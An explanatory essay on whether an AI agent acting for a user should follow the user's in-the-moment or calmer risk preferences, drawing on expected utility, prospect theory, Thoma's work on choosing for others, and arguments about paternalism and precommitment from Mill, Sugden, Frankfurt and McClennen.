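# Should an AI assistant follow a user's momentary or reflective risk preferences?

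## Risk preferences and the choice an assistant faces

A risk preference, or risk attitude, is how much average payoff a person will give up to avoid or take on uncertainty about an outcome. Two people who want the same things and agree about the odds can still choose differently because their risk preferences differ, and one person can choose differently on a bad day than on a good one. This variation complicates the design of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as trading or booking with little supervision. An agent that takes risks for a user has to act on some risk preference, and the user may have given it more than one.

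Suppose an investor holds $10,000 of shares in a single company. On a quiet Sunday, she tells her agent to sell if the position falls 10 per cent. By Thursday, after a bad day in the market, it is down 9 per cent, and she tells the agent to cancel the limit and double the stake. Thursday's order expresses her *momentary preference*, the risk preference a person expresses or acts on at the time of the choice, whatever state the person is in. Sunday's order is a *calm judgment*, something she decides or endorses outside the heated moment, either beforehand as a plan or afterwards as a verdict. She may also have an *idealized preference*, which is what she would want if she were fully informed, clear-headed and consistent, even if she never reaches that state. The term *reflective preference* covers both calm judgments and idealized preferences.

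A user's momentary risk preference can be more cautious than his reflective one. A saver fifteen years from retirement might plan to stay invested, then take fright when the market crashes and order his agent to sell everything in his retirement account. An agent with safeguards only against extra risk would carry out his order at once.

### Expected utility and the risk premium

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, introduces risk attitudes through the example of two diners. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both know the dull one will seat them. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the dull one.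 An agent that knew only how they rank the restaurants and how likely they are to get a table could not make the right booking for each of them.

The usual way to put numbers on such choices is expected utility, the average of the values (utilities) of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The theory holds that a rational person prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

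Suppose a coin flip would leave the investor with either $6,400 or $14,400, and that she has no other money. The average payoff is $10,400. If each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before, a convenient way to model her utility is as the square root of her wealth. The two outcomes then have utilities of 80 and 120. The expected utility is 100, which is also the utility of a sure $10,000, so she is indifferent between the two. The $400 of average payoff that she would give up for certainty is her risk premium. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral person and negative for a risk-seeking person, who would refuse even a sure $10,400 in order to keep the gamble.

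A risk premium does not reveal the reason for the caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives that second kind of caution a term of its own. For a gamble with two outcomes its formula is

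value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight the person gives to that probability. Someone who values every dollar equally, but gives an even chance a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5, values the coin flip at 6,400 + 0.45 × 8,000, which is $10,000. The premium is $400 again, for a quite different reason. (Clatterbuck and colleagues let utility measure only how much a person values outcomes, so on their reading anyone who maximizes expected utility is risk-neutral by definition. Many economists let the bend in the utility function carry the caution, as in the square-root example.) An agent that watched the investor turn down one gamble could not say whether she had little use for more money or a strong dislike of ending up with less.

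### The reference point and prospect theory

Both formulas assign a value to a person's final position, but people tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from some level, called their *reference point*. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose and not how they should, starts from that observation. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave the mature version of the theory, which has three main parts.

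*Loss aversion* is the tendency of losses to weigh more than gains of the same size. Before accepting an even chance of losing $100, the median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment wanted an even chance of winning about $202. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that a further $100 matters less the further a person already is from the reference point. It makes people cautious about gains and bold about losses, since someone who is already well down feels the next loss less. The formula for the value of a gain or loss x combines these two parts:

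v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, which set how much the curve bends, and 2.25 for λ, which makes losses count more than twice as much as equal gains.

*Probability weighting* is the tendency to give small probabilities more weight than they have in expected utility, and moderate and large ones less:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

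The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At the median for losses, a 5 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11 per cent. For a gamble with at most one gain and one loss, the theory multiplies each outcome's value by its weight and adds the results. With more outcomes, the weights depend on how the outcomes rank.

On Thursday, the investor's shares are worth $9,100. If she doubles her stake to $18,200, a move of about 5 per cent will gain or lose her $900. We assume that a gain and a loss are equally likely, so doubling and selling leave her with the same amount on average.

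If she still measures gains and losses from $10,000, selling makes her $900 loss final, which the formula values at about −895. Doubling gives her an even chance of breaking even or losing $1,800, valued at about −748, so doubling has the higher value. If she has accepted $9,100 as her new starting point, selling is worth 0. Doubling is an even chance of winning or losing $900, valued at about −239, so selling has the higher value. The shares, odds and formula are the same in both cases, so the change in reference point alone reverses the choice.

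Much less is known about what moves a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice. A change of wording can be enough to move it. In an earlier experiment of theirs, which Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble, although the options were the same. An agent that reports "you are down $900" instead of "your shares are worth $9,100" may therefore help produce the preference it then has to decide whether to follow.

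The frightened saver is harder to explain with prospect theory. Diminishing sensitivity should make him hold his investments in the hope of recovery, while the extra weight on a small chance of ruin should make him sell. The theory can predict either choice, depending on the numbers and his reference point. It is better at explaining why risk-taking shifts than at predicting what a particular user will do next.

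The estimates also come from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat fee and chose among hypothetical gambles. Twenty-two of the 25 were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and bold about likely losses and unlikely gains. But the cash values they put on the same gamble in successive sessions had a correlation of only 0.55, averaged across students. A formula fitted to medians therefore poorly describes an individual's preferences on a given day.

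### Why the order may have changed

Thursday's order may reflect a change in the investor's beliefs rather than in her attitude to risk. She may have read that the company just won a large contract, and now think a rebound more likely than she did on Sunday. If she is mistaken, the right response is to give her better information, but a well-founded belief may justify a new plan even if she is as cautious as before.

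Or her circumstances may have changed. Suppose she has just inherited $100,000 and the agent offers her the earlier coin flip, which would now leave her with $106,400 or $114,400. Her utility is still the square root of her wealth, but her risk premium drops from $400 to about $36, because a swing of a few thousand dollars now matters less to her. She will take gambles that she would have refused on Sunday, although her attitude to risk has not changed. Losing a job could have the opposite effect and make the saver's retreat from shares quite sensible.

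A person's risk preference has changed if she will give up a different amount of average payoff to take or avoid a risk, while her finances and her beliefs about the odds stay the same. If the investor thinks a rebound is no likelier than before and is no richer, but will now pay for the chance of getting back to $10,000, the agent has to choose between two attitudes to risk. Real cases are seldom this clear, because a bad day can make her both more confident of a rebound and more eager to gamble on one. Probability weighting is also easy to mistake for a belief. The saver may correctly say that the chance of ruin is 5 per cent and still act as if it were 11 per cent.

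### Whose wishes, and in what role

"Do what the user wants" is too vague to choose between Sunday and Thursday. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what it is told from one that does what its user intends, and reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that extremely literal obedience is not the aim. Watching what people do doesn't help much either. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, those suggested by people's choices and clicks, are not a sufficient target.

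Clatterbuck and colleagues separate three kinds of risk preference. Stated preferences are those a user reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain the user's behaviour, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy the user's deep values and commitments. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that deep preferences might be the ideal target, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit. They argue that where deep preferences differ from the other two, developers should impose constraints that do not come from user input.

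Stated and revealed preferences can each be momentary or reflective. Both of the investor's orders are stated preferences, and if she traded by hand, selling at the limit and doubling the stake would both be revealed preferences. Only deep preferences offer a way to rank the two orders, and they come close to what this section has called idealized preferences. An agent that aims to follow stated preferences therefore still has to choose between Sunday's order and Thursday's. It will probably follow the later one by default, without anyone having argued that it should.

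How an agent should treat risk also depends on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A *proxy* represents its user and should reproduce the user's own attitude to risk, much as an estate executor or a press representative acts for someone else. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good outcomes, so its developers set or tightly limit its attitude to risk, and users choose among tools with different settings. Their example is a set of model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, none of which is all shares or all bonds. Between 1970 and 2014, the conservative portfolio, with 30 per cent in shares, would have returned 8.1 per cent a year, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. The aggressive one, with 80 per cent in shares, would have returned 10 per cent a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent.

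Under the tool model, users influence how much risk the assistant takes mainly when they choose the tool, and most people probably do that when they are calm. The model therefore tends to favour the investor's cautious Sunday preferences, unless she can switch to the aggressive version on Thursday with one tap. The proxy model favours neither set of preferences, because a faithful proxy has to represent someone who is cautious on Sunday and bold on Thursday.

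### Taking risks for someone else

Doctors, trustees and next of kin faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out the options in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), using the example of a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise does not shorten it, an average loss of 1.8 years. Choosing the first means accepting a risk premium, an extra 0.2 years of expected loss in exchange for certainty. Many decision theorists now think that a rational person may choose either. If so, the value of the outcomes and their probabilities do not settle what a doctor should choose for the patient, even when doctor and patient agree on both.

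Thoma distinguishes three views. On the *deferential* view, the person choosing should adopt the patient's attitude to risk if it is known, or otherwise a best guess after a reasonable effort to find out. On the *required* view, the person choosing should adopt one particular attitude for others, whatever the patient's own, such as risk neutrality or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. On the *permissive* view, the person choosing may apply any rationally permissible attitude, including their own.

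Intuitions differ on whether we must defer to someone's known risk attitude when choosing for them. Buchak finds it natural that we must, while the philosopher Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. Practice does not settle the question either, since in a meta-analysis that Thoma cites, people's predictions of what others would choose bore little relation to what they then chose for those others.

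Thoma approaches the problem by asking what a risk attitude is. Suppose the doctor picks the risky treatment for a patient who would have picked the safe one, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. If a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting the outcomes one values, the patient hasn't missed out on anything. But if people also value safety or a good chance for its own sake, the patient has missed out, because the doctor exposed them to a danger they minded in itself.

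The same test applies to the investor. Suppose the agent doubles her stake, the shares recover, and the following Sunday she is horrified to learn what it did. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a way of keeping her money, but if she dislikes having her savings at risk, she has lost something even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues count the distress and thrill of taking risks among the reasons a risk attitude might matter in itself. On that reading, the saver's fear deserves some weight even if selling is a poor investment decision, because he is the one who feels it while his account falls.

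Whether an assistant should defer to a user's risk attitudes depends partly on whether those attitudes matter in themselves or only as means to the user's ends. If they matter in themselves, the ordinary reasons for respecting what people value apply to them too, and Thoma finds the deferential view very plausible. If they are only means, an agent that takes another reasonable route to the same ends still serves the user's good. Respect for autonomy might still count against overriding the user, but Thoma doubts that it applies to every habit of choice. If someone always takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces, a shopper who picks the right-hand one for them isn't being disrespectful. Risk attitudes may well matter more than that and be closer to traits of character or to resolutions. Even so, a cautious person may be content to have someone more daring act for them. The same person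 may value some risk attitudes in themselves and hold others only as means, and Thoma expects the two to be hard to tell apart in practice.

Thoma's central case gives the patient a single attitude to risk, which the doctor knows. The investor has put two on record, so an agent that sincerely sets out to defer to her still has to decide which of them to defer to, or whether to look behind both. The deferential view therefore divides into three answers, and the required and permissive views lead to a fourth:

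- The agent can follow what the user wants now, which means doubling the investor's stake and selling the saver's account.
- It can follow what the user thinks in calmer moments, which means keeping the investor's limit and leaving the saver's money where his plan put it.
- It can follow what the user would want on full reflection, which means acting on its best estimate of that wish even if it matches neither order.
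- It can apply a standard that does not depend on the user's attitude, which means taking the level of risk that suits the user's finances and goals, however bold or frightened the user happens to be.

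## The case for following what the user wants now

An agent that follows momentary preferences may warn the investor or the saver first, but it does what they ask. The argument for this has three premises:

- A person whose money or body is at stake has authority over the risk.
- That authority belongs to the person who is choosing now, not to an earlier or imagined version of them.
- An assistant that second-guesses instructions is less predictable and harder to trust.

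Defenders can add that a change in someone's willingness to take risks is often a sensible response to a change in their situation.

### Authority over one's own risks

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

Mill gives the example of a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is only possible, Mill thinks the passer-by should just warn him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. On this view, others may correct the man's beliefs about the bridge but should let him decide how much risk to accept.

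In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good. One is that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. The other is that choosing for oneself has value however the choice turns out. Dworkin thought the first could support only a presumption against interfering, since outsiders sometimes know better. An AI agent may well know more about markets than its user does. The second argument does not depend on the user's skill, and it applies well to risk attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a risk attitude may be central to a person's sense of who they are, so that acting against it is alienating even when the outcome is better. But Dworkin concluded, against Mill, that such interference is justified in a significant range of cases.

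Dworkin's influential definition of paternalism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent; and
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

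Suppose the agent receives Thursday's order but leaves the limit in place for the investor's benefit, without telling her. This is paternalism, because the agent controls her account and so is stopping her, without her consent, from doing what she has decided to do. A broker that blocks the same trade only to protect itself from lawsuits is not being paternalistic.

An agent that openly declines the order but leaves her free to place it herself is a harder case. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him. A user's authority over her own risks is therefore a better argument against obstructing her than for a right to the agent's help. The difference between refusing and obstructing shrinks if people come to trade and pay mainly through their agents, because a refusal then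 leaves them with no easy way to act.

### Authority at the moment of choice

If the investor agreed on Sunday that the agent should hold her to her limit, her authority over her money does not settle which order the agent should follow. Defenders of momentary preferences need to show that this authority belongs to the person choosing now.

One argument comes from Mill's explanation of why nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery. He wrote that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who cannot leave gives no such evidence by staying. Similarly, once the investor is trying to cancel her limit, her continuing consent no longer supports it. Mill was more willing to hold people to contracts about money, but a contract has another party who relies on it, whereas the investor's limit is an agreement only with herself.

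The economist Robert Sugden has developed a much fuller version of this position. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he set out to defend consumer sovereignty without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. His criterion, as he explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, values each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on each time they face a choice. A set of options that contains everything in another set and something more is better for the person, whatever they turn out to want. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he gives the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether she will later spend it on a world cruise or leave it to stray dogs.

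Sugden rejects the idea of an "inner rational agent" whose steady preferences lie beneath the changing ones. He instead describes a continuing person who regards her future preferences as her own, even if she would now like them to be different. On Sunday, the investor makes that day's decisions and leaves Thursday's until Thursday, when she is free to deliberate but does not have to.

Sugden gives an example of the idea in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*. On Friday he plans to spend a sunny Saturday cleaning the patio, but on Saturday he goes to the seaside instead. A café owner there, who expected such impulses, has bought extra crab. She has catered to what he wants when he arrives rather than to what he had planned, and he is glad of it. An agent built on this model would expect users to change their minds and might, for instance, keep the saver's money in funds he can sell without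 a penalty.

Sugden and Ben McQuillin make the point more exactly with a model of a wine market. Each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one of money, which stands for everything else they consume. They plan to spend a quarter of their budget on wine in each of two periods, but when the second arrives they want to spend three-quarters. If nobody foresees the change, the price of wine rises from 1/3 to 3 units of money, and each consumer drinks half a unit in each period. If traders foresee it and store wine, the price is 1 throughout, and each consumer drinks a quarter of a unit in the first period and three-quarters in the second. The traders give consumers what they want in each period by ignoring their earlier plans.

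The criterion has surprising consequences. Suppose the saver sells his shares in a fright in the morning, buys them back at the same price in the afternoon, and pays a $20 fee each time. He ends up with the same shares and $40 less. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, Sugden (2007) argued that the opportunity to make a series of individually reasonable choices has positive value even if the series leads to a clear loss, but that the opportunity to constrain oneself has zero value. An assistant that applied this strictly would let the investor drop her Sunday limit at any time, and would place no value on a setting that made the limit irrevocable.

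Sugden is more cautious about applying the criterion. He designed it for public policy, and he accepts that some people would want external constraints on their choices, for example to help them resist addictive products. He concedes that the criterion may need amending for problems of self-control, but thinks such problems are exceptional. They are likely to be more common among people who use an agent to trade or bet than among supermarket shoppers.

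One can oppose paternalism without going as far as Sugden. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) defends a more moderate approach from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They discard only choices that are clear mistakes, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because he thinks they contain meat. On their approach, if someone's remaining choices between two options still vary with the circumstances, it is indeterminate which option is more in that person's interest.

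If the investor was not mistaken on either day, this approach does not favour Thursday's order over Sunday's. A defender of momentary preferences can answer that the agent has to act, and on Thursday it can only ask the investor what she wants then. That is a good reason to let her decide, but it does not show that her latest wish is better for her.

### Predictability and trust

Drawing on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Clatterbuck and colleagues say that an agent aligned with a user acts to the user's benefit, is under the user's control, and behaves predictably. Following instructions supports control and predictability. If the agent first estimates whether the investor really means her order, the result depends on a guess that she cannot inspect. She may learn to hide her mood, or keep money where the agent cannot reach it. Responsibility for a loss also becomes less clear. Clatterbuck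 and colleagues argue that users can share responsibility for what a well-aligned agent does, but the investor could reasonably deny responsibility for a trade that went against her order.

More control does not always bring better results. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that cautious people who picked every investment themselves might choose safe ones each time and end up with much less for retirement. This is one reason financial advisers offer packages.

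Predictability also supports clear rules, whichever preferences they favour. If an agent told the investor on Sunday that she could not change her limit until the following week, and kept to that, she would know what to expect. The appeal to trust is therefore a strong argument against secret or improvised second-guessing, but a much weaker one against a restriction that the user understood when she accepted it.

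### When a change of mind makes sense

Losing money can make a person more cautious without making her less rational, just as an inheritance could make the investor bolder. Suppose that a woman's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. She considers an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. If her wealth is w, the sure amount c that she would find equally good satisfies

ln c = ½ ln(w − 1,000) + ½ ln(w + 1,000)

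which gives c = √[(w − 1,000)(w + 1,000)]. Her risk premium is w − c.

With $10,000, she values the gamble at √(9,000 × 11,000), or about $9,950, so her premium is about $50. With $2,500, she values it at √(1,500 × 3,500), or about $2,291, so her premium is about $209. She would now give up about four times as much to avoid the same gamble, although her utility function has not changed. An agent that did not know about her losses could easily mistake her new caution for panic.

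This argument gives the investor less support. Her $900 loss would raise the premium from about $50 to about $55, so with this utility function she should take slightly less risk on Thursday, not twice as much. She would need another reason to double her stake, such as a $10,000 bill due in full on Friday.

With logarithmic utility, a person would pay about 0.5 per cent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of it, whether they have $10,000 or $2,500. Suppose a saver wants to sell all his shares after a market crash. The crash has shrunk his shareholding along with his wealth, so it gives him no reason by itself to sell everything, although losing his job as well might.

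Emotions can carry information too. A user who feels uneasy about sending money to a charming new business partner may have noticed evasive answers but be unable to say what is wrong. Fear can also show people what they care about. When the saver made his plan, he had to predict how a crash would feel. As Sugden recounts, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people underestimate the effect of strong feelings when they are calm. Thaler and Sunstein see this as a problem for people trying to keep to their plans, but a defender of momentary preferences can conclude that the saver now knows what the risk is like to live with, which he didn't know when he accepted it.

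The weight his fear deserves depends on its cause. It deserves more if he has realized that he could not pay his rent after another fall in his pension's value than if a disaster film has left him jumpy, because only the realization is relevant to his decision. Even someone who is right to dread a loss may greatly overestimate its likelihood.

### Drink, fraud and manufactured moods

Suppose a user comes home drunk and tells his agent to bet his savings on the next day's football. Mill made an exception to his rule against interference for anyone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly, and a very drunk user plausibly falls under it. The user has authority over his money only if he can understand what he is doing with it.

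The drunk man is also a problem for the view that authority belongs to whoever is choosing now, because he is the one choosing. A defender has to add that the person must be capable of making the choice. Concern for users' trust gives reasons both for and against stepping in. He may be furious in the morning if the agent has placed the bet, but an agent that infers drunkenness from spelling mistakes will obstruct sober people who type badly.

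According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *soft paternalism* permits intervention when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, to give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning. If they then make a voluntary choice, others must respect it. Under this approach, the agent could hold the bet until morning and ask again, provided the match has not started by then.

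Fraud raises a different problem. Suppose a caller posing as a bank employee tells a woman that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one at once. She may feel more cautious than ever. She orders the transfer because she thinks it is the safest thing to do, so carrying it out would defeat her momentary risk preference. The caller has hidden the risk from her, so respecting her authority to decide whether to take it is a reason to tell her about it. The agent does not have to consider what she wanted earlier or would want on reflection, because she already wants to keep her money. She also would not trust an agent that noticed the fraud and kept quiet.

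The choice is difficult when the agent has warned her and she still believes the caller. If the agent only suspects that the caller is lying, Mill's rule for uncertain dangers suggests that it should let her go ahead. If it is almost certain, she is more like the man on the unsafe bridge, who doesn't want to fall.

A product can also create the mood it then responds to. For example, a trading app might flash an investor's loss in red, show her that one good trade would win it back, and offer to double her stake. Mill considered a similar problem with gambling-houses, whose keepers profit from encouraging others to gamble. He saw considerable force in the argument that people should choose "as free as possible from the arts" of such promoters, but did not decide whether it justified punishing them.

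Sugden is less troubled by this kind of influence. Thaler and Sunstein complain about an airport stall that uses the smell of cinnamon buns to lure travellers away from fruit and yoghurt. Sugden replies that the smell is just a nudge, and that anyone who objects to it presumably assumes the travellers' true preference is for the fruit. But unlike a bun stall, an agent acts for its user, and if its maker earns a fee on every trade, the user has reason to distrust both the mood and the offer.

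Her wish to double the stake is still her own even if the app prompted it, since most wishes have outside causes. Overriding it would restrict her because of something the app did. A defender of momentary preferences can instead argue that the app should not provoke the mood and that, if it does, the agent should tell her plainly that her shares are worth $9,100 and ask again.

### What a defender can concede

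A defender can therefore accept a competence threshold, a check for deception and a ban on inducing moods in users, because none of these requires the agent to decide how much risk the user should take. But they must apply to cautious orders as well as bold ones. An agent that questioned users' competence only when they wanted to gamble would challenge the investor and let the saver sell everything without question, so its policy would favour caution.

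The competence threshold must also be one that people with strong feelings can usually meet. Mill's exception for excitement, if read broadly, could cover almost anyone after a bad day in the market, and the agent would then follow only calm judgments. A narrower test would require the user to be able to say what she could lose, how likely that is, and what else she could do. The investor can pass this test because she knows that doubling might cost her another $900, that a further fall is as likely as a rebound, and that she could sell instead. The agent can remind her of Sunday's limit, but if she repeats the order, it doubles her stake.

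## The case for following what the user thinks in calmer moments

An agent that follows calm judgments keeps the investor's Sunday limit in place on Thursday, even if she repeats her order to cancel it. Calm judgments include plans made beforehand, such as that limit, and verdicts reached afterward, such as being glad a week later that the agent refused to double her stake. Plans and verdicts need separate defences because a plan may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, while a later verdict can only be predicted, and the agent's action may change what the verdict turns out to be.

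### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors into danger. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to stop him when he tries to get free. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment. Verbeek (2007) explains in *Rational Self-Commitment* that, on Elster's definition, a person commits herself by removing some of her future options when that is easier than resisting them later. A milder kind of precommitment leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a workplace savings scheme that charges a penalty for early withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave.

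In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that Ulysses told them, because his order covered the case in which he would later contradict it. The investor, by contrast, set a limit without saying what the agent should do if she tried to cancel it. The argument from precommitment is therefore much stronger for a user who says "don't let me change this before next Sunday" than for one who only says "sell if it falls 10 per cent". When a user sets a limit, the agent could ask which she means and agree with her on any delay before she can loosen it.

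The investor explicitly consented on Sunday but withdrew her consent on Thursday, and a defender of momentary preferences will say that only Thursday's answer counts. Verbeek offers a reason to follow Sunday's plan. He imagines a modern Ulysses who walks home past a bar called the Sirens and knows he will want to join his friends when they call to him. Ulysses can sensibly decide beforehand because he has grounds to distrust the judgment he will make at the door. By contrast, Verbeek's Mark is an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive and foresees that he will soon feel otherwise. Mark has no reason to distrust his older self, so he should not restrict that self's choices.

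On this view, a plan does not take priority just because it came earlier. The investor can expect to judge badly on a day she is losing money, so her limit resembles Ulysses' decision. But a 30-year-old who orders her agent never to sell shares, even after she retires, is more like Mark, because she may have good reason to be more cautious at 70.

### Desires that people disown

Sometimes a person disagrees with her own desire while she has it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what he called a second-order volition. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. In a 1971 passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt writes that this addict can meaningfully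 describe what moves him as "a force other than his own".

Suppose the investor says on Thursday, "I know I'm chasing my losses and I hate it, but double the stake." An agent that refuses does not have to rank her Sunday preferences above her Thursday ones, because she rejects her desire to chase losses on Thursday too.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, similarly suggests that tempted people keep their values while an urge or a fear interferes with acting on them. Economists often treat temptation as a temporary switch in preferences, but Pettigrew objects that someone whose preferences had simply switched would not feel torn. He compares tempted people to an anxious traveller who goes a long way by land to avoid flying, as if a plane crash were much more likely than she believes. The frightened saver may be in the same position if he still thinks his plan is right while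 he orders the sale.

It can be hard to tell temptation from a real change of heart. Pettigrew describes two dying atheists who each call for a priest. Bill does it out of terror. Brenda does it because seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome converted her shortly before her fatal accident. Pettigrew thinks Bill is tempted and Brenda has changed, but their requests could sound the same to a nurse.

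Frankfurt also says less about why the second-order desire should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it has no obvious authority over the first-order one. A gambler's wish to be rid of his love of risk might come from passing guilt. And if the investor wants to double her stake and has no misgivings, only her earlier plan or later judgment can count against the order.

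### Keeping to a plan

People can depart from their plans without any change of mood. Suppose the investor enters a prize draw that gives her a 25 per cent chance of reaching a final round, where she can take $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. When she plans ahead, she compares a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with their median estimates, gives the chance of $3,000 a value of about 334 and the chance of $4,000 a value of about 386, so she plans to gamble. If she reaches the final, the formula gives the certain $3,000 a value of about 1,148 and the gamble about 898, so she wants the certain money. Planning one thing for a situation she foresees and doing another when it arrives is called dynamic inconsistency. Her formula hasn't changed, and she has learned only that she reached the final.

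A person who expects to change her mind could bind herself in advance or plan around the change. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third possibility, *resolute choice*, in which she follows her plan because she adopted it. In *Connections* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1990, he presents it as a solution for people whose way of evaluating risks does not fit expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier share the underlying idea that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves her concerns best overall, even when it requires an act that does not itself serve them best.

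According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen's model requires a plan that the person can defend both when she makes it and when she carries it out. She can defend it because planning saves resources that she values at both times. This makes his argument less useful against the investor's Thursday order. She may agree that keeping her limits generally saves her money and worry, but if she thinks keeping this one will cost her more than the habit is worth, the plan does not meet his requirement.

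The economist Mark Machina (1989) gave a related reply in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, arguing that people who depart from expected utility theory should not treat each stage of a gamble as a fresh start. The investor has already run a 75 per cent risk of winning nothing, and that risk was part of what she chose. If she still counts it in the final, she compares the same two chances as before and gambles as planned. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The child who loses cannot demand another toss by pointing out that his mother prefers tossing, because he has already had his chance.

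His reply shows that the investor can keep to her plan without contradicting herself, but it is less clear that she must. Someone offered the same final-round choice on its own would take the $3,000, and many people would say that a risk that is now over should not affect the choice.

Resolute choice can also require you to carry out a plan when doing so no longer benefits you. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and the money arrives before you have to drink it, so drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen think you should drink it anyway if you did well to adopt the plan, a conclusion many people find absurd. An equally resolute agent would enforce limits that no longer had any point.

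The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a more flexible approach. He thinks there is rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that planners should consider how they will see things when the plan ends. If the investor will probably regret doubling her stake, that is a reason to keep her limit, though not a decisive one, because Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided.

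### Paying to go back and forth

Changing one's mind repeatedly can be expensive. Suppose the investor's broker charges $10 to set a limit and $10 to cancel one. Each Sunday evening, while the market is closed, she feels cautious and pays for a limit, then feels bold on Monday morning and pays to remove it just before trading begins.

| Time | Order | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| First Sunday | Set the limit | $10 |
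| First Monday | Cancel the limit | $20 |
| Second Sunday | Set the limit | $30 |
| Second Monday | Cancel the limit | $40 |

After four weeks, she has paid $80 for a limit that has never been in force while the market was open. She thought each change was worth $10 when she made it, but she would have been better off never setting a limit.

Pettigrew rejects the common view among decision theorists that this kind of vulnerability is a sign of irrationality. In his example, someone pays for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, then pays again in the afternoon to swap it for *In the Heights*, which was free all along. He points out that this person had no reason to expect both offers, and that no fixed preference would have done better in every situation, because what counts as doing better differs between the morning and afternoon preferences.

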